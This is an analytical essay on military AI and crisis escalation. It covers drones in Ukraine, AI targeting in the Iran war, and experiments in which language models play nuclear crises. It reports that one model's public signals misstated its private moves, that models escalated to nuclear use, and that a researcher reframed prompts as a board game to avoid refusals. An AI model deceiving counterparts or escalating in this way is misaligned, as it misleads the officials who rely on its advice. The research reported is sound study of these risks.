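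Russia's partners also learn from its combat experience. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as a learning community whose members exchange battlefield lessons and help each other evade sanctions. Drawing on think-tank reports, it cites an estimate that China supplies 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian site that builds Shahed-type drones. Russia tests these Iranian designs in combat, and Iran uses the lessons in weapons for the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

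Most of this exchange involves parts, labour and airframes, so it is weaker evidence that Russia has shared guidance software or training data, which are also harder to steal. CSIS found that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption greatly slows the copying of its software. China may be learning from both the Russian and Ukrainian armies, since the Kyiv Independent reports that both buy most of their fibre-optic cable from China, often from the same suppliers.

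Armed groups have also learned from the war in Ukraine, although its influence is sometimes overstated. Sudanese militias and Mexican cartels have reportedly adopted fibre-optic drones, according to the Atlantic Council. But Kempkey and colleagues note that drone attacks by cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021, before the full-scale invasion.

### Targets and missiles in the Iran war

In Ukraine, onboard AI mostly helps a drone hit a target that someone has already chosen. The United States used AI in its 2026 war with Iran to help choose the targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, said on 11 March that his systems could "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, a commentary by the Pakistani researcher Nimra Javed for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, quotes him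 and cites a White House count of 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day.

According to reports that Javed cites, the Maven Smart System, a product of Project Maven, combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications. It could help to identify targets, propose courses of action, assess the damage after a strike, and draw up a new list of targets.

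The evidence for these claims is uneven. The commander confirmed that US forces used AI to process data, but the details of Maven's role come from press reports, and the target count comes from a government with an interest in showing success. The count covers only what US forces hit. It does not measure how many targets the software found, how many officers would have found without help, how many suggestions they rejected or how many strikes hit the wrong place.

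Javed also cites a report that the United States hit more targets in the first four days than in six months against the Islamic State. The comparison is weak evidence of software's effect, because the White House count includes 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial sites, and the Islamic State had far fewer of either.

Faster targeting could nevertheless empty arsenals sooner. For example, an air force that has 12,000 missiles and fires two at each target would run out in 60 days if it struck 100 targets a day, and in 20 days if it struck 300. To fight for 60 days at the faster rate, it would need to start with 36,000 missiles or have factories that could deliver another 400 a day during the war.

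A longer list of targets leads to more strikes only if a shortage of known targets had been limiting them. If the limit was the number of aircraft or launchers, a longer list would change little. AI can also reduce the number of weapons needed per target, as it has in Ukraine. If the number of targets triples but each takes two drones instead of eight, total drone use falls by a quarter.

Javed reports that the war depleted the US stock of Tomahawk cruise missiles and that the Navy asked for a 1,200% increase in production, which, taken literally, is thirteen times the previous rate. She acknowledges having no evidence that targeting software caused the extra demand. A campaign of this size would have used many missiles even if officers had planned it by hand. But planners may enlarge stocks and factories because they expect faster targeting, before anyone has measured its effect. Rivals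 would then see thousands of new missiles and have a reason to enlarge their own stocks.

### Whether smaller wars make great powers race

Kempkey and colleagues ask whether wars that do not set great powers directly against each other make a great-power war more likely. For the indirect effects, they multiply three quantities: the rate of crises between great powers, the share of crises that become wars, and a factor for the instability that smaller wars add, where 1 means no effect. If great powers had a crisis every ten years and one in twenty led to war, the risk would be 0.5% a year, and a factor of 1.2 would raise it to 0.6%. These numbers are illustrative, because the paper does not estimate the factor's size.

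Drawing on case studies and earlier research, the paper judges it "close to certain" that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, and likely that they intensify arms-race dynamics. It calls the resulting rise in the risk of great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". The evidence from Ukraine strongly supports the claim about development. The claim about racing is harder to establish because, as the paper concedes, much of the spending might have happened anyway. The US Air Force's drone fighter programme, for example, predates the full-scale invasion.

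A war elsewhere can also lead two rivals to build up arms without either reacting to the other. If American and Chinese officers both watch Ukraine and order drones, the result looks like a race but is closer to parallel modernisation. In Richardson's equations, the war would raise *g*, each state's own reason to arm, and leave *k*, its reaction to its rival, unchanged. With *a* at 1 and *k* at 0.5, raising *g* from 1 to 1.5 lifts the final level of arms from 2 to 3, but the build-up still levels off. The build-up becomes more dangerous if each side also concludes from the war that the other's drones could be decisive, since that would raise *k*.

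Kempkey and colleagues write that the war in Ukraine arguably shows that drones favour defence, because they have made massed armoured attacks ruinously expensive. Some of the resulting spending goes on nets, sensors and interceptors, which threaten a neighbour less than missiles do. Kostiuk and colleagues find that air defence far behind the front once cost much more than attack, but the costs are now roughly equal, partly thanks to cheap interceptor drones. By Jervis's reasoning about costs, this change should dampen a build-up.

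Events in 2026 suggest that drones, which had been stopping attacks, may now be helping them. Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February, largely because it had scaled up its drone operations, according to Horowitz and colleagues. In May Russia had its first net monthly loss of territory in years, while Ukrainian drones were hitting supply vehicles far behind the front.

### Ukraine and the Pacific

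A war over Taiwan would be fought under very different conditions from the war in Ukraine. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, which is too far for ordinary FPV drones but not for a Hornet. Ukraine's workshops are on the same landmass as the front, whereas American drones would have to be in place before the fighting started or survive an ocean crossing. Software trained to recognise trucks in Ukrainian fields would need new data to identify ships at sea. A 2026 RAND report cited by Kempkey and colleagues forecasts that cheap machines will become more valuable but that sophisticated ones will remain important.

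Ukraine's naval drones may be more relevant to Taiwan. They have struck Russian ships at Novorossiysk, hundreds of nautical miles away, after the fleet moved from Sevastopol to escape them. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that a country without a conventional navy can stop an enemy from using nearby waters, which is close to what Taiwan would need to do. For the United States, the war with Iran may be the better guide to munitions, because its navy would depend on many of the same missiles in the Pacific.

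## How faster decisions can turn a crisis into a war

In Ukraine and Iran, AI sped up wars that had already started. In a crisis, the two sides have not begun to fight, so a government that acts on a mistaken warning could start the war it was trying to avoid. Having to decide faster leaves it less time to check whether the warning is correct.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the key officer on duty when a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear strike, and he had time to doubt the warning. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts that he suspected a computer error and decided not to report the warning up the chain of command. Petrov later explained that the system showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve far more. If he had passed the warning on, Soviet leaders might have retaliated at once, although they might also have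 doubted it.

### From a radar echo to a rival's reply

Suppose a radar picks up fast-moving objects near a border. Software classifies them as missiles and recommends a response, an officer approves it, and a battery fires. The other country then has to work out what the shots mean. AI can help with each of these steps, any of which can go wrong.

AI lets a state monitor far more sensors than its analysts could watch, so it is more likely to notice a real attack. But real attacks are so rare that most alarms are false, even from a good sensor. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The table uses made-up figures for how likely an attack was before an alarm and shows how likely it is afterward.

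| | Peacetime (1 in 100,000 that day) | Crisis (1 in 100 that day) |
|---|---|---|
| **One sensor gives an alarm** | 1% | 91% |
| **A second sensor agrees** | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| **A second sensor sees nothing** | 0.01% | 9% |

Even if better software cut false alarms tenfold, about nine in ten peacetime alarms would still be false. In a crisis, an alarm is probably real, but the probability of an attack drops from 91% to 9% if a second sensor detects nothing. Taking a few minutes to check that sensor could prevent a war. The two sensors' errors must be independent, however, because radars that share the same software may both mistake a storm for missiles.

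Classification software has no past nuclear wars to train on, and its users can also choose examples badly. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviets put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

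CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* predicts the opposite error. Because wars are rare, software trained on past events would tend to treat a rival's unusual movements as routine. That is plausible if the training data cover everything the rival does, but worried officials could again select which data to use, as they did for VRYAN.

An officer may accept a computer's recommendation too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. Psychologists have observed this bias in pilots using flight simulators, but nobody knows how common it would be among officers facing a nuclear warning. Petrov resisted it. Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that decision-support tools will be fundamentally destabilising because they replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. Petrov's sense of how the Americans would start a war is an example of what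 might be lost, although Johnson's argument is theoretical.

Software could also give officers more time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so if software cuts the analysis of an alarm from ten minutes to two, leaders gain eight minutes for checking, but they lose this benefit if they fire sooner instead. Armed forces also value speed for its own sake. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Admiral Cooper, the US commander in the war with Iran, said that AI helps leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". That speed is an advantage in a war, but in a crisis it gives a rival that expects to be too slow a reason to act first.

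If the response is automatic, a mistake can spread before anyone notices it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems wiped about $1 trillion off the stock market within minutes, though the market recovered. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, but no one has the authority to halt the automated systems of two rival navies.

The rival may also misread what it sees. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes a thought experiment by Horowitz in which the American ships blockading Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis carry autonomous weapons that would fire at any Soviet ship breaking the blockade. Moscow might have believed this and turned its ships back, but it could not have seen the software and might have suspected a bluff. Rivals may misread ordinary precautions too. In crisis games that CSIS ran in 2023, players wanted more surveillance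 of a rival but worried that its automated warning systems would mistake this for preparation to attack.

### An invented crisis

In the following invented timeline, two countries, Arland and Borland, quarrel over a strait. Both keep their missiles at exposed sites, where a first strike could destroy them. To check an alarm, each side needs four minutes to search the area with a second radar and another eight to reach the other government by telephone. The last two columns show how long each side allows between an alarm and an order to fire.

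| Day | What changes | Arland | Borland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both follow their peacetime procedures | 20 min | 20 min |
| 3 | Arland installs software that classifies radar tracks and drafts orders | 14 min | 20 min |
| 5 | Borland fears losing its missiles before it can decide, so it installs similar software | 14 min | 13 min |
| 6 | Arland stops telephoning Borland before it fires | 8 min | 13 min |
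| 8 | Borland also gives up the call and lets a local commander decide | 8 min | 5 min |
| 9 | Arland lets a local commander decide and no longer waits for the second radar | 3 min | 5 min |
| 10 | Borland does the same | 3 min | 3 min |

At 02:00 on day 11, Arland's software classifies echoes from a storm as incoming missiles. The commander approves a launch at 02:03. A minute later the second radar shows no incoming missiles, but by then Borland has detected Arland's. Borland fires at 02:07, though a telephone call could have cleared up the mistake by 02:12.

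People approved both launches, and neither government wanted a war. Each cut its decision time because the other had done so or soon might. In a similar story from NDU Press (2018), the US National Defense University's publisher, China and the United States stumble into a limited nuclear exchange in less than two hours, although neither has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

Stories like these can show that a chain of events is possible, but not that it is likely. Arland and Borland had to hurry because their missiles were exposed, and Jervis noted that exposed missiles tempt a state to fire first.

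### When a state doubts that it could strike back

Nuclear powers try to avoid that predicament with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides have one, neither can gain by attacking first. Many states rely on submarines and mobile launchers for this because they are hard to find.

AI might make nuclear forces easier to find by combining satellite images, other sensor data and public information. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND, an American research organisation, thought such analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. According to *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), the same researchers considered AI-controlled doomsday machines unlikely and worried more about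 people taking greater risks. In a World Economic Forum article (2018), Edward Geist, a co-author of the research, said AI might make people believe that "they're going to lose if they hesitate".

Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers and its rival has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average 10 would survive, and the chance of losing all 20 is about one in a million. If AI raised the rival's success rate to 90%, only two would survive on average, and the chance of losing them all would be 12%. The state would then need 100 launchers for an average of 10 to survive. This calculation assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', but in practice one good type of decoy might save most of them.

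A state might find a 12% chance of losing all its launchers intolerable. But its rival would face an 88% chance that at least one survives to retaliate, which should deter most governments. A second-strike capability can therefore still deter an attack after its owner has lost confidence in it. No public evidence shows that any state can reliably track most of another's missile submarines, so for now the danger comes mainly from what governments believe about whether these forces would survive.

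A state can only guess its rival's success rate. Javed argues that states will no longer know how many warheads, launchers and decoys are enough, and that this will affect states with small arsenals most. A worried state could build more launchers, which might alarm its rival. In a crisis, it could also disperse its launchers from their bases, which would make them harder to hit but could look like preparation for an attack.

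Another option is to delegate launch authority, so that an attack on the capital would not prevent retaliation. US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in various circumstances. The Soviet Union went further with a semi-automated system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once someone had switched it on, radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If they detected any, the system checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

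A system like this could make a crisis safer, because leaders who are sure their forces would retaliate can wait out an ambiguous alarm. But delegating the decision to launch also lets more people, or a machine, start a nuclear war by mistake. In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an AI version for the United States. Washington and Beijing have since affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

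Automating nuclear response can also make a conventional war more dangerous. CSIS warns that a state attacking its rival's military networks might blind the rival and set off an automated nuclear response. The Soviet Dead Hand system required signs of a nuclear explosion as well as lost communications, which would have made such a response less likely.

Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames in which Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues gave experienced players a tool for hacking a rival's nuclear command system. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups that had it launched a nuclear attack. These figures alone do not show that the tool caused the attacks, because they include no comparison with groups that lacked it.

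### Staged crises with human players

False alarms, biased data and runaway automation have all occurred, but no known war has begun because two sides' software left them no time to check. Researchers have therefore simulated crises, some played by language models and others by people.

The best-known wargame about machine speed is in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In its scenario, China was the dominant regional power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All sides had AI and autonomous systems, and players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. The speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. Yuna Wong, the lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. She also recalled that the first human deaths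 "really raised the temperature".

The report, which RAND calls exploratory, covers conventional conflict, not nuclear war. Its evidence about speed comes from a single game, with no comparison game in which the machines were slower or absent. The outcome also partly reflects how people decided the imaginary machines would behave. The game makes escalation at machine speed a reasonable concern, but it cannot show how likely such escalation is.

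Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) compared responses to the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed plane, a kind of comparison that RAND's game lacked. The drones were remotely piloted rather than controlled by AI. Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams the aircraft was a drone, and for the other three it was a crewed plane with four people aboard.

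All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If the same three teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, chance would have produced this split once in 35 times. One officer summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator." A survey of 158 US military officers also found that they favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

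Real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Drones may still cause more incidents. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect no retaliation. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make it politically easier to use force. If drones tripled the number of incidents, the overall risk of escalation would fall only if each incident were less than a third as likely to escalate.

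The results of the RAND and Lin-Greenberg games conflict less than they seem to. Human deaths raised the stakes in both, and Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to talk, which several members used to argue colleagues out of a strike. A machine that returns fire within seconds would leave no time for that discussion, even if the only loss so far was a drone.

CSIS's games instead varied whether players knew how advanced a rival's AI was. The 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience, represented a state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. In the first round, before any fighting, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The choices of the group that knew about the rival's AI did not differ significantly from those of the group that did not. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

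That conclusion goes too far, because games with only 29 players could easily have missed a moderate effect. The games also tested the effect of knowing about a rival's AI, rather than the effect of AI itself on a crisis. CSIS itself concludes that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely once fighting has begun.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

Governments might automate nuclear launch because the danger makes their threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Schwartz and Horowitz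 suggest that an automated launch system could work the same way.

Three experiments in Britain tested this. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Participants first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one version, Russia's leaders kept control of the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public read one version, and members of Parliament (MPs) read both. The table compares the automated threat with the threat under human control.

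| | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is nuclear use more likely if NATO defies the threat?** | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No significant difference |
| **Are people less willing to defy it?** | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by 9 points |
| **Is an accidental launch more likely?** | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

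The second experiment left out a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which may explain why one effect weakened. The MPs' answers are puzzling because they were more willing to back down from a machine even though they thought it no more likely to fire than a human. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the machine, or may have thought retreat would be easier to explain to voters.

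These results are evidence that automation could make a threat more effective, but the advantage is small and inconsistent. The experiments removed the problem in Horowitz's Cuban example by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. In a real crisis, intelligence agencies might not be able to confirm this. The participants' fears of an accident are evidence of what people expect from such a system, but not of how often it would fail.

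Nuclear threats can also contribute to an arms build-up. In the first experiment, explicit threats of either kind increased the British public's support for military spending and reduced its support for nuclear disarmament, compared with the vague warning. A government that automates its weapons to win one crisis may therefore face a better-armed opponent in the next.

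## What language models do in simulated crises

Wargames with human players are slow and expensive, so the ones described so far had only seven teams or 29 players. A language model can play through a crisis hundreds of times in a day. Researchers have therefore begun using models to play leaders and their advisers, partly to learn what they might recommend now that armed forces use them for planning and intelligence.

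In a typical experiment, a researcher describes a country, its forces and its quarrel with a rival, and tells the model to act as the country's leader or adviser. The model picks from a list of actions, which may range from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear strike. The researcher gives each action a severity score. Some experiments end after one choice. In others, a program works out the consequences, adds them to the description and prompts the model for its next move, while another model plays the rival. Models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a protest on one run and an ultimatum on the next. Researchers therefore repeat each experiment and count how often the model chooses each action.

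In an early and much-cited study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let several models run invented nations. According to a summary by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, most models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and some developed arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

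Also in 2024, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario. Most later experiments lack a similar comparison with humans, so it is hard to say whether a model that escalates in a third of its games is more dangerous than the officers it would advise.

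### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the experiment that drew the most attention. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, invented two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played their leaders. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

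On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Each action had a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to the starting positions, to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A nuclear move had a 5–15% risk of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen action with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

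The table shows how often each model reached four of these steps. Each model's percentages are out of 14, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Step reached, or a higher one | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **125:** announces that it is considering nuclear weapons | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| **450:** tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 86% | 79% | 64% |
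| **850:** threatens major cities with nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **1,000:** all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight available concessions. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never offered a symbolic gesture of restraint, even when losing. They reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice by accident after GPT-5.2 chose less severe actions. A forum critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its title from that ratio.

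Claude's public signals were least reliable at dangerous levels of escalation. At low levels they matched its actions 84% of the time, but when it chose an action valued between 200 and 500, the action was more severe than its signal 70% of the time. If a government expected this kind of deception, a telephone call like the one that could have saved Arland and Borland would be of little use.

News reports used the 95% figure to mean two different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied it to nuclear threats, while Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) applied it to nuclear use. Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and that at least one side reached step 450 in 95%. The second figure may overstate actual use because it includes steps 850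 and 950, whose own descriptions call them threats.

The share of games with such a choice also doesn't show how rare these choices were on any one turn. By one count in the paper, models chose step 450 or higher 28 times before the last turn of a game, out of roughly 600 choices, or a little under 5%. An average game had 31 choices. If each had an independent 5% chance of being this severe, about 80% of games would contain at least one. The low rate per choice isn't reassuring, since one such choice may be enough to start a nuclear war, but it is easier to compare with results from experiments that count single decisions.

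### The rules and the deadlines

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and territory decided who won. A side that conceded therefore lost territory to any rival that did not concede even more. The rules subtracted military losses but did not count civilian deaths or voter anger, and mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Some scenarios added pressure, such as a warning in one that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". The absence of concessions is much less surprising under these rules than in a game where compromise could succeed.

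Payne anticipates the criticism that the Cold War setting primed the models. He replies that a recognisable setting lets them draw on relevant knowledge, that every model played both countries, and that the same prompts produced very different behaviour. These are good reasons to think the models have styles of their own, but the setting and rules may still have made all three more aggressive. To test that, someone would have to run the same crises with rules under which a restrained player could win.

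Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal, at least for GPT-5.2. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It reached step 450 in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. If its six wins and six losses had been distributed at random, it would have lost all four games without a deadline about one time in 33. But the deadline games also had different scenarios, including a threatened first strike and an attempt to overthrow the government, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

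He suspects that GPT-5.2's caution came from training in which human raters reward answers they consider helpful and harmless. If so, the training raised the model's threshold for escalation but did not prevent escalation. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI does not disclose the details of the training. A buyer who sees a model show restraint in an open-ended test cannot assume it will behave the same way when told that time is running out.

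Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and he expected newer versions to replace his models soon.

### The same model in other experiments

Two papers from August 2026 put GPT-5.2 in other nuclear crises. Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They cast real states as the decision-makers and asked eight models for a recommendation, five times per prompt, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

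Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Scale AI, which promotes "agentic warfare". The company has an interest in how such tests turn out, but these results do little to promote its product.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a much harsher test. The model advises the only nuclear power in a contest over an imaginary resource. Nine rounds of escalation have already happened, and the model chooses only the last move. A nuclear launch guarantees victory, and the enemy cannot retaliate. Touchent tells the model that the leadership expects to win, without mentioning civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the scenario as an academic board game because some models refused to answer when asked directly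 about a nuclear strike.

The results for GPT-5.2 differ enormously:

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 decided | How often it chose nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation from five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Moves over as many as 40 turns | Step 450 or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Moves over 12 to 20 turns | Step 450 or higher in 100% of games |
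| Touchent | One final move, with launch certain to win | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use therefore depends on what the experimenter rewards and how many chances it gets, so an army could not look up a single rate before buying the model. Touchent's design can help test whether anything besides the goal of winning restrains a model, but it is a poor guide to ordinary crises, in which a nuclear attack is rarely free of risk.

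Both papers tested models newer than Payne's. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. It did so more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers. In Touchent's English-language test, Gemini launched every time its side was losing or level, and 53% of the time when its side was winning. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when losing and never when level or winning. Neither paper repeats Payne's games, so it is unclear whether newer models would play them differently.

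### Words, menus and missing costs

Small changes in wording can have large effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6, playing a side that was already winning, launched in 40% of Touchent's runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to write all analysis in English raised the rate to 93%. When the added instruction asked for analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Each version was run only 30 times, but the differences between 0%, 40% and 93% are too large to be due to chance.

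Touchent suggests that Japanese texts, including films and comics about nuclear destruction, associate nuclear weapons with their victims more strongly than English texts do. This is a guess, since nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data, and no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

Jensen and colleagues found that a model's answers can change even when the prompt stays the same. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10% when advising the United States. By comparison, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised a model's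 rate by at most eight percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may reflect their real policies, because the models cited China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first in a quarter of a small sample of answers written for China.

Training data may also explain why models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private, because deterrence depends on being believed. A model that learned from published texts would get a distorted picture. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

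Panda and Reddie also argue that these games provide evidence about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. This is a strong objection to replacing human players with models, but researchers could still use the games to find out what a model might advise.

Giving models few options can also make them look more rigid than they are. In the arms-control scenarios, Jensen and colleagues let models choose only whether to cooperate, and two models declined about 70% of the time. When the researchers repeated a small sample with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed cooperation with conditions each time. In the escalation scenarios, they chose it in only 12 of 64 answers. Offering only two options therefore probably understated how often models would choose some form of cooperation, but the limited options are less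 likely to explain the escalation results.

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, tested what happens when the prompt includes the domestic and human consequences of war that Payne's scoring left out. He asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate its support for an invasion from 0 to 100. He used five scenarios resembling recent or feared wars and varied seven facts in each, with two possible values per fact. This produced 640 versions, and he ran each one 100 times.

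The average score was 35. Raising domestic support from 25% to 65% added about 26 points, and raising the chance of a quick victory from 30% or less to at least 70% added about 23. If these two effects simply add, the average score would be about 11 when support and the chance of victory were both low, and 59 when both were high. Heavy casualties, economic damage and international condemnation each lowered the score by roughly 5 to 10 points. Civilian deaths had the smallest effect of any negative consequence in the combined results.

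So this model responds to domestic opposition when the prompt mentions it. A game without voters leaves out one of the strongest influences on its answers, although voters who wanted a war would push them toward war. Other models differed widely, with average scores from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A higher chance of victory lowered Claude Sonnet 3.5's score, which Chupilkin calls paradoxical. All these models are now old, and newer models may respond differently to the same facts.

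### Choosing whether to limit autonomous weapons

Most of these experiments concern crisis escalation, but *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also examines choices that could lead to a build-up. In one scenario, the defence minister of a mid-sized country must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. The outcomes form a prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

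The full set has 1,535 scenarios based on six types of game, and 15 models played them. On average, models chose the action that was best for both sides combined in 61% of cases. The figures for two games show how much they differed:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
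| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 57% |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, accelerating is the textbook choice for a minister who cares only about his own country, so a low score does not mean that a model misunderstood the game. Gemini 3 Flash followed the textbook most closely. It usually accelerated where restraint could not benefit its country and usually held back in the stag hunt, where restraint could. Claude and GPT-5.2 held back more often in the prisoner's dilemma, where restraint puts a country at a greater disadvantage. They may have been responding to how responsible an option sounded rather than to its consequences. A defence ministry and the citizens of a rival country would probably disagree about which model was safest.

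The scenarios also include election manipulation and medical malpractice, so the 61% does not measure military behaviour alone. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, wrote the scenarios and then judged whether they were realistic. Two people checked a sample of 30 and agreed on the type of game in 26. Cobben and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they knew they were being tested and had changed their behaviour, and found them in only 0.34% of cases. Changes to the rules improved the joint outcome by up to 31%, and adding a mediator worked best.

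### From a game to a real decision

People who cite these experiments as a warning often combine three claims: that models escalate in games, that officers would follow the models' advice, and that armed forces will let models decide whether to escalate.

There is good evidence, from several teams and many models, that language models escalate in simulated crises. This escalation includes nuclear threats, even in games where nuclear use is rare. How often models escalate depends heavily on the rules, the wording and the model, so no rate from a game can be used to forecast a real crisis.

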